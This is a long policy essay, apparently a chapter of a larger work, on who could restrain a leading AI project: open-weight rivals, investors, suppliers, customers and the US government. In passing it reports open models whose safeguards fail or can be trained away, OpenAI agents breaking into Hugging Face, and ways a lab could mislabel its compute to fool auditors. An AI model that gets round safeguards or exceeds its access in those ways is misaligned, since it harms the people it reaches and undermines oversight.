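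People alive today also have more reason to favour a close race. A future civilisation might be so rich that even a small share of its resources would give a person nearly everything they could want. Getting some share would then matter far more to them than getting a large one, so it makes sense for them to prefer a race whose winner can't keep everything. Bostrom says only that a close race is more plausibly desirable from their point of view, since they would also die in a catastrophe.

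### What Bostrom could not foresee

In 2016, when Bostrom was writing about openness, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and a typical AI model did one narrow task. His list of things a project might share doesn't include the weights of a trained model. He assumed that rivals who had a project's published ideas and code would still need computing power and data. But the weights are the product of large amounts of both, and anyone who downloads them gets the trained model without paying for the training. He also could not have known that most of the leading open models would come from China, or that governments would treat models as goods to license for export.

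People who have a model's weights can run it on their own computers without sending any data to the developer. They can train it further for a particular task, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models, lists these among the benefits of open weights. The institute also uses open weights for some of its own safety research, because certain studies require access to a model's insides.

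Developers who release a model's weights usually don't release the training data, the complete code or a full account of the training, so most models called "open source" are only open-weight. The licence may also restrict how the model is used, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Above all, a recipient doesn't get the chips needed to train a successor. Even running the largest models takes expensive hardware, since two trillion parameters at one byte each would fill 2,000 gigabytes of memory.

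Developers adapt open-weight models far more often than they train better ones from scratch, because adapting a model costs far less. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. The company behind the programming tool Cursor built one of its models on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A developer can't take back model weights once it has published them. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and fix weak safeguards, but anyone can copy published weights, share them and train the safeguards away. Publishing weights also takes a means of control away from governments. The US export controls of June 2026 applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).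 The controls worked because Anthropic held the only legitimate copies of its Mythos and Fable models. A similar order couldn't recover weights that people had already saved on thousands of computers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

One way to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models is to take the best open-weight model and check how long before its release a closed model reached the same score. Epoch AI does this with its general capabilities index, and its *Open-weight models* lists results for narrower skills. AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking.

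| Test | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, published October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2) and 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI's simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI's hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |
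| Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

AISI's short tasks were 70 exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. One of its simulated network attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and they include no active defenders.

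AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. The gap in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured for most of 2025, but Epoch's general index shows no such narrowing. AISI's results also do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it the best open model at hacking but still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

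Open models may be further behind than public tests suggest, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. If so, Epoch's four-month gap would be almost eight months.

For many customers, it hardly matters that open models lag behind closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026) write that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

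### Why companies give models away

Chinese developers have strong commercial reasons to publish weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that they were behind the leading American developers, and that publishing won them trust and users abroad, though it cost them revenue. Luong describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. These motives fit DeepSeek and Moonshot well, since neither company was famous outside China before its models became famous.

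A company can also profit from giving something away if this increases demand for something else it sells, a motive Bostrom identified in 2016. Nvidia is the clearest case, because it sells chips and people need chips to run open models. The same reasoning may apply to Xiaomi, which could use better AI in the phones it sells, and to Meta, which earns its money from advertising. Mistral can charge businesses for help running models on their own computers.

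A company with these motives can change its mind about openness when its position changes. Meta became known for its open Llama models, but Muse Spark, which it released in April 2026, is available only through Meta's own service, according to Epoch's data. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but not of others, such as Qwen3-Max.

### Could an open project get there first?

An open project would first have to overtake the closed ones, and publishing makes that harder. A closed project can use everything an open one publishes and add its own secrets, while the open project learns much less in return. Celera's critics accused it of taking advantage of the public genome project this way.

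Open projects have managed to follow the leaders with much less computation. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, less than a tenth of its speculative estimate for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. A follower needs less computation because it knows what can work and can train on the leader's answers, which American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing on an industrial scale. The leader has nobody to copy, so Kimi K2.5 is weak evidence that Moonshot could move ahead with as little computation.

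An intelligence explosion would probably leave open projects further behind. In the earlier worked example, a tenfold speed-up in the leader's research makes any gap ten times as large by the time the follower speeds up too. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index. A tenfold increase would widen that gap to 80 points, more than five years of progress at the usual rate, unless the leader's discoveries leaked.

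An open project could still win. The leading company might decide to publish its weights, or a government might pay for an open project with enough chips to compete. Regulators might hold back closed projects and leave open ones alone. Or the last step might depend on one idea that a small group finds first, as in Bostrom's model. But a developer about to build a superintelligence would have much stronger reasons to stop publishing than Meta or Alibaba had. So the first superintelligence seems unlikely to come from a project that is still open at that point. An open model is more likely to match it some months later, if the leader has not prevented this.

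### Dispersing power and inviting scrutiny

The case for openness starts from distrust of whoever would otherwise control AI. Users of a closed model depend on its owner and on the owner's government, as Anthropic's foreign customers discovered in June 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), American restrictions on AI made businesses more interested in open models. Open weights also let researchers check a developer's claims about a model without the developer's permission.

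Opponents can answer that a copy of today's model gives its users little influence over the next one, because only those who own the chips can train successors. Open models can even create a new kind of dependence. In a letter, US Senator Cotton warns that Chinese open models have become dominant, and wants customers abroad to build on American ones so that the United States can set "standards, norms, and dependencies".

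Some supporters of openness hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Bostrom doubts this, and points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside us. If all the AIs come from the same published code, they may also share the same flaw. His objection is strong against relying on openness to control superintelligence, but weaker against today's open models, which people can still switch off one by one.

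Supporters of openness have a stronger argument about scrutiny, since outside researchers can study a closed model only as far as its owner allows. AI companies have restricted access even for evaluators they invited. Kokotajlo's plan to give 10,000 researchers monitored access would provide some of the same scrutiny without a release, but it depends on the company to carry it out.

### Arming attackers and shortening the leader's margin

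Opponents of openness worry most about misuse. Software makers often publish a fix in their source code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. When AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. In another evaluation, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

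Supporters of open models can reply that the same tools help people find and repair security holes, and that Firefox's developers could deliver their updates sooner. Defenders can also use the best closed models for several months before attackers get an open equivalent. AISI describes this period as time to prepare but warns that it is short. This reply works better for software than for biology, because a company can update a browser in days, faster than anyone can immunize a population.

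Amodei takes a middle position. SiliconANGLE reports him as saying that Anthropic has never called for a ban on open weights and that he considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The decision to release weights would then depend on tests beforehand, which seems right because a release can't be undone. But somebody has to decide which capabilities are dangerous, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones. Its opponents have commercial interests too. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter against regulating open weights, and most of the large companies behind the letter do business with open models.

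The other objection to openness is that it leaves the leading project less time to be careful. If open models are four months behind and the leader pauses for six months to work on safety, anyone will be able to download a model as good as the leader's before the pause ends. At present, though, first place on Epoch's index changes hands so often that a closed rival would overtake a pausing leader long before an open one did. Open models would matter more if the leading companies agreed to pause together, because the companies could monitor one another but not everyone who had downloaded a strong model and had the chips to improve it.

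### New restrictions in 2026

The United States has so far avoided a general ban on Chinese open models. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a panel of officials from several departments approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China. The success of Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

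In August the White House told AI companies which models it wanted to test before release. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the plan covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, although open ones might be reviewed later if they made a breakthrough. This exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters most for open models, which developers can't withdraw afterwards. It makes more sense as a way to help American open models compete with Chinese ones.

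The government then turned to narrower measures. In October it ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). By 18 November officials were also discussing a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters article that NDTV published as *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*. A broader licensing scheme for weights could face a court challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution.

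*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. Computing power is one such point. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries to train their models (*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, The Korea Times, 2026). The rule could slow the next Chinese models but does not affect models that people have already downloaded.

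China may itself restrict its open models. On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam reports that the criteria for models include training with at least 10²⁶ calculations, having two trillion or more parameters, and ranking among the world's top ten. The first criterion would not cover a model like Kimi K2.5, which was trained with about a seventeenth as many calculations, but the ranking criterion might.

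The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. The controls would therefore push China's best developers towards selling access to their models while keeping the weights private, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. It is unclear whether posting weights online would count as an export. The public consultation ended on 15 November, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the ministries announced the draft.

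## How far do investors, suppliers and customers constrain the leading project?

A developer needs its investors, suppliers and customers, so they might be able to restrain it even without the legal force of export controls. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, gives them little influence. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research and raises as much money as it wants. A few executives make the important decisions, and only the US government could stop them.

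A competing view, from May 2025, is that AGI will come from an ecosystem of firms. A developer lacks the money and computers it needs, so whoever provides them gets a say in what it does. To earn the money back, it has to sell AI to businesses, and most businesses need other firms to adapt a model to their work. Those firms keep some of the income and influence. Serving customers also uses chips that could have run experiments, so a company that has to earn money improves its AI more slowly. Supporters accept that this view would stop applying once superintelligence existed. They claim only that economic dependence would slow progress towards superintelligence and give governments a way to influence developers.

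### Investors with money but no votes

Anthropic's prospectus lists $141.1 billion raised by the end of June 2026, with $131.7 billion still held in cash and short-term investments, as Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In five years the company had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money.

Anthropic's bills are about to grow. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) puts the company's obligations and planned investments at $895 billion, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months. Anthropic has enough cash to cover that $70 billion almost twice, but only about 15% of the total.

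The share sale in November brought in more. Anthropic sold 956 million new shares and existing holders sold another 24 million, while Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others were to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. The public radio station WGCU gives the total as more than $107 billion. The banks running the sale also had an option to buy 147 million shares, which would bring the number in the sale to 1.127 billion. After the first day of trading the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), so the 980 million shares were roughly 7% of those outstanding.

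Anthropic's investors have little control over the company because its founders keep a majority of the votes on general matters. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026), Google's parent, Alphabet, owns nearly 10% of Anthropic and Amazon owns close to 11%, but neither can vote its shares on such matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the shares generally regain a vote only if their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer.

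The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors can't dismiss Amodei directly, and Zvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees support them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a warning in the filing that the company may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Unhappy investors can sell their shares or refuse to provide more money, but with well over $200 billion in hand after the sale, Anthropic may not need more for some time.

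Going public has changed what Anthropic discloses more than who controls it. The prospectus showed how much the company spends on computing power and roughly what for, and it must now report every quarter. But these reports come out weeks after the quarter ends, so the public might not learn until August about a change that began in April, and an intelligence explosion could be over by then.

Anthropic is also exempt from some of the usual rules for listed companies. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

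### Suppliers who own the machines

Suppliers of computing power have more leverage. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which could physically switch the machines off.

In practice, contracts make it difficult for suppliers to cut off the leading project. Anthropic has promised $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the computers, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Zvi quotes. The suppliers presumably have to provide the computers in return. Anthropic also spreads its work over four makes of chip, so losing one supplier would hurt but probably not stop it.

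SpaceX may be freer to withdraw as a supplier. Your AI Reference (2026) cites a CNBC report that SpaceX and its customer can each end their contract for a data centre in Memphis with 90 days' notice. Musk could therefore take chips away from a competitor, though he would lose rent of $1.25 billion a month.

A supplier also may not know when to act, because it knows how many chips a customer rents but not necessarily what the customer does with them. If Anthropic moved most of its rented chips from answering questions to automated research, Amazon might not notice. Even if it did, it might not want to object, because its stake in Anthropic is worth about $159 billion.

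Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, so no outside data centre company could stop a leading project there. But both companies need outside money. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Google's capital spending now exceeds the cash from its operations, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company. Capital spending also exceeds operating cash at Amazon, Meta and Oracle. If lenders lost confidence in AI, these companies might have to build more slowly, but the reason would be poor returns rather than danger.

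### Could AI earn enough?

*AI 2027* relied on a forecast that the leading company's revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2027. Much of this would come from AI agents that replaced workers, with research agents priced at up to $20,000 a month. Supporters of the ecosystem view doubted the forecast because they expected rivals less than a year behind to force prices down, and businesses to need time and help to use the agents.

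The figures for 2026 are not equally reliable. Anthropic's come from its own filings, while the recent ones for OpenAI come from unnamed people.

| Company and period | Revenue at an annual rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $46 billion | Prospectus, quarter multiplied by four |
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $68 billion | Revised prospectus, quarter multiplied by four |
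| OpenAI, September 2026 | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, reported by Axios |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion | One unnamed source, reported by Reuters |

The two figures for OpenAI conflict, possibly because they measure different things. Reuters' source also said OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters. Another quarter of the same growth would bring it to $100 billion a year by the end of 2026, well ahead of the forecast. Investors expect about $74 billion at the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), but revenue would then need to grow only another 35% in the following six months to reach $100 billion. So far, doubts about how much money AI could earn look mistaken.

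The doubt about prices has held up better. Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026) reports that the payments company Ramp found almost no growth in US businesses' spending on AI models in August and September, although they were using the models more. Ramp's economist attributed this mainly to falling prices. In *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), Morningstar expects the leading developers to stay profitable, but accepts that customers who buy through other companies' platforms can switch models with almost no effort.

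Anthropic needs other firms to sell its models, but it depends more on a few large customers than on a broad ecosystem. It keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after partners' fees and marketing are also deducted. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. Freedom Bunker guesses that they were Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and the programming tool Cursor, which SpaceX has since bought. If this is right, a competitor now owns one of Anthropic's largest customers. A customer of that size can demand a discount, but it also loses out if it can't offer Claude to users who want it.

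Customers mostly punish companies for flaws they can see in the products. Zvi attributes part of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to users who disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI's growth reportedly sped up after it launched Astra in September, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in, but customers did not desert it.

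### Customers or research?

No developer publishes a full account of how it divides its computing power. The shares below are shares of spending, and several are estimates.

| Developer and period | Serving customers | Research, training and internal use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | More than half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI, from reported figures |
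| Anthropic, 2025 | About 40% | About 60% | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 52% | Prospectus and estimates |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% | Prospectus and estimates |

The last two rows come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which had to estimate the cost of free access to Claude. Over that year, Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold while its spending on research computing grew about fivefold. In early 2026, it earned almost seven dollars for each dollar of computing power it used to serve customers, so customers were paying for far more computing power than they used.

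Revenue from selling AI pays for computing power that can be used for research, which weakens the claim that selling AI slows research. But Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so today's revenue pays for next year's experiments, while serving customers today uses chips that could otherwise be running experiments. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that customer demand is growing much faster than the supply of computing power.

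Some Google researchers have been short of computing power. Andrew Dai, who wanted to improve how AI understands images, left because he concluded that he could not get enough of it inside the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026). Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that he left for OpenAI less than two years later, shortly after Google cut his team's share of computing power in favour of another project.

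During an intelligence explosion, a company might stop serving customers and use every chip for research. Judging by the table, this would give Anthropic at most one and a half times as much computing power for research, and OpenAI, on its 2025 figures, about twice as much. Serving customers therefore slows research by at most a factor of about two in the short run, which is small compared with the tenfold speed-up in the earlier worked example.

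### Zuckerberg's proposal

In September 2026 Zuckerberg proposed using this division of computing power to make AI safer. He wrote that companies should commit the "significant majority" of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He said Meta had already made this commitment. He also argued that customers will not want AI agents that don't do what they ask, and that companies are liable for the harm their models cause.

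Meta's commitment is hard to judge without figures. The Standard's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* describes it as covering work on creating products for users, which could include training new models. If the commitment applies to all of Meta's computers, choosing posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram might also count as serving people. Meta might then keep its promise without giving up any research.

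Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, proposes in Townhall (2026) that each leading developer use at least 75% of its computing power to serve businesses, researchers and the public. For Anthropic, this would cut the share for research from about 66% to 25% or less. But Anthropic's spending on computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its computing power kept growing at that rate, after about eight months a 25% share would give research as much computing power as it had before the change. A fixed share would therefore delay research once but not stop it from speeding up again.

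An inspector would also have to check the numbers, and couldn't do that just by looking for large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 went on the final training of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments and on producing training data.

Dean and Larsen (2026), who both also worked on *AI 2027*, describe in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* how an audit of AI companies' use of computing power could work. Each company would log every job its chips ran and separate research that makes AI more capable from everything else. It might publish the split every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. In their example, research on capabilities falls from 66% to 20% of computing power, while customers get 51%.

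Dean and Larsen warn that this basic version would not be robust enough. A company could label capabilities research as something else or run it on another firm's computers. It could also train new models on its conversations with customers, so that serving them would improve the AI. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

### When investors want speed

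Investors may want a developer to go faster, contrary to the ecosystem view that dependence on others slows it down. As Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company's main business plan is to have its AI improve its AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anyone who buys shares on that basis has a reason to object to delay. OpenAI has also competed for investors on speed, telling them that it added computing power faster than Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*.

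Fixed contracts add to the pressure to continue research, because Anthropic has to pay for its chips even if it pauses. For now, it might offset some of that cost by selling the computing time its researchers weren't using, since Anthropic says its customers want more than it can supply. If demand fell, the chips would stand idle during a pause, and the company would have more reason to resume research.

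The votes that protect Anthropic's founders from outside control would make the company safer if the founders used them to resist investors who wanted more speed. They would do so only if they wanted to go slower themselves, and Zvi thinks Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

Dependence could also end as AI improves. A company whose AI can do the work of consultants and software firms no longer needs them to reach its customers. It would need chip factories and power stations for much longer, because replacing those would take physical construction. Anthropic has considered designing its own chips, but would still need another company to make them. Investors might lose their influence first. Anthropic already has enough money to cover the payments due in the next year, so it could get through an intelligence explosion of only a few months without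 raising more.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors, and had clear legal authority to dismiss him.

The OpenAI board that removed Sam Altman did not have the money, the computers or the loyalty of the staff. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI about $13 billion and supplied its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

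Even Altman needed Microsoft, which is fair evidence for the ecosystem view. But Microsoft and OpenAI's employees used their power against the board, the only body whose job was to restrain the company. Microsoft did this without a board seat, so Google and Amazon may have more influence over Anthropic than their non-voting shares suggest. If Anthropic's trust ever tried to remove Amodei, it could face the same opposition from founders with half the votes and suppliers with highly valuable shares.

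The dispute is weaker evidence about how staff would respond to a specific danger, because the board barely explained its decision and never told staff that a particular system was unsafe. Employees have since shown more concern about the speed of research. Thayer writes that over 1,300 people at leading AI companies signed a 2026 open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier". If enough of a company's staff threatened to resign over a training run, they could probably stop it, as long as the company still needed people to do their work.

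## Will governments or militaries take over the leading project?

A company's staff can refuse to work on a training run, but a government can forbid the run, order the company to do something else, or take the company from its owners. Most leading developers are American, so the US government's powers and plans matter most. A state can play at least six roles in an AI project.

| Role of the state | What it does | Main legal means in the United States | Nearest example by December 2026 |
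|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys models and services | Ordinary procurement law | Pentagon contracts of July 2025 |
| Regulator | Forbids some actions or sets conditions | Export-control law, consumer protection law, or a new act of Congress | Suspension of Claude Fable 5 |
| Security provider | Helps to keep out spies and saboteurs | Secrecy rules in classified contracts, or voluntary cooperation | Classified tests of new models |
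| Shareholder | Owns part of a company | An agreement with the company, or a new law if the company is unwilling | Stake of 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel |
| Commander | Decides what the company builds and for whom | Defense Production Act, within limits | Threat to use the act against Anthropic |
| Owner | Holds all or most of the company | An act of Congress, with compensation | None among the leading AI developers |

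Nationalisation here means the state acquires ownership or direct command of a project. Soft nationalisation means strong state control without ownership. A government can command a company without owning any shares in it, and owning a tenth of a company may give it no say in what the company does.

### What the law allows

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, comes closest to giving the president command of a private project without new legislation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes how the government might combine two of its powers under the act: compelling companies to accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense", and controlling the distribution of essential supplies and facilities. It could then claim chips and data centres for its own project until nobody else had enough left to train a frontier model,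 even though shareholders would still own the AI companies.

No president has used the act this way, and a court might not allow it. Under the government's own rules, a company can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. So it is unclear whether the act could make Anthropic build a version of Claude without its usual restrictions. President Biden used the act more modestly in 2023, to require developers to report their largest training runs. Trump cancelled that requirement in January 2025.

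The US government would almost certainly need Congress's approval to take ownership of an AI company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without Congress's approval. The constitution also requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, and OpenAI has sought new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Buying both at those valuations would cost about $2.7 trillion, roughly three times the annual US defence budget.

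Congress has approved temporary government control of private companies before, though during a world war. In 1918 it let President Wilson take over the telephone and telegraph companies, and he gave them back a year later.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected superintelligence by 2030. He stressed that he was not saying what he wanted to happen, and that he would normally oppose heavy government involvement in industry.

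His main reason is that a private company probably can't protect its models against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. That would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection for data centres, some of which only a government can provide. He also thinks officials will not let an unelected chief executive control what may be the most powerful weapon in the world. An intelligence explosion would require quick decisions, such as whether to delay a training run for three months when safety tests are ambiguous and a rival may have stolen the model, and he doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up. Finally, he expects the United States to want a single Western effort that can outpace China and stop other countries from building their own superintelligence.

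Aschenbrenner thought the government's relationship with the AI companies would probably resemble the Defense Department's relationship with its contractors Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and he did not expect soldiers to take over the laboratories. The companies would merge more or less "voluntarily" into a joint venture with the government, which would be at least a soft nationalisation. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

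Aschenbrenner expected officials to act late and then very quickly, as they did in the Covid pandemic. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the possibility of an atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner thought officials might act on AI after models automated office work, after a frightening demonstration such as an AI hacking critical systems by itself, or after proof that Chinese spies had got into American AI companies.

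In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It recommended giving the executive branch the authority and money to sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI the highest priority for supplies. Neither measure would require merging any companies.

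After a year of research, Gladstone AI, a company that advises on national security, claimed in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States. But it also warned that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. Merging the companies would bring any spies already inside them into the project, unless the government vetted everyone again first.

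### Why a takeover may be unnecessary

Many technologies essential to armies have stayed in private hands. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, an online essay, gives electricity as an example. Every tank factory depends on it, yet private companies developed and spread it, and the government is just another customer. The same is broadly true of steel, explosives and computing. The essay argues that large-scale nationalisation is expensive, and that a state can keep its secrets and its technological superiority without it.

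These examples show that military importance alone doesn't lead to nationalisation, but they are less helpful if superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner thinks. Unlike a power station, it could be stolen by copying a file, and the company that built it might be able to overthrow a government, which no electricity company has ever been able to do. Aschenbrenner prefers the comparison with nuclear weapons, for which private companies make components but never possess a finished bomb. Today's models seem closer to electricity, since officials have mostly been content to buy them.

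Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that governments can be heavily involved without centralising AI development. Guards, vetting and inspectors can protect three companies as well as one, though at greater cost. The government could also supervise several companies and decide which risks each may take. So most of Aschenbrenner's reasons support strong state control but not a merger. The exception is his wish to build a lead over China, because pooling chips and researchers might speed up the work.

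Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He uses "soft" nationalisation more broadly than this section does, to include small public shareholdings and profit-sharing. He fears that officials would decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions get developed, and he prefers broad taxes and general rules. His argument is about what the government should do, but it also bears on what the government is likely to do, because Trump holds a similar view. News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports that he told *Time* magazine in September that regulation could put companies out of business, and added, "I don't have to destroy the industry".

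### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department's July 2025 contracts were worth up to $200 million per company. That is about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026, so the department could not put much pressure on the company just by taking its business elsewhere.

The American military was already using Claude, including, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain.

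They chose the declaration, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk in March. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), this was reportedly the first time a US company had publicly received the label, which is usually for firms linked to foreign adversaries. The label threatened Anthropic more than losing a contract did, because it could stop other military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge suspended the designation, but an appeals court in Washington refused to, and the case was ongoing in July.

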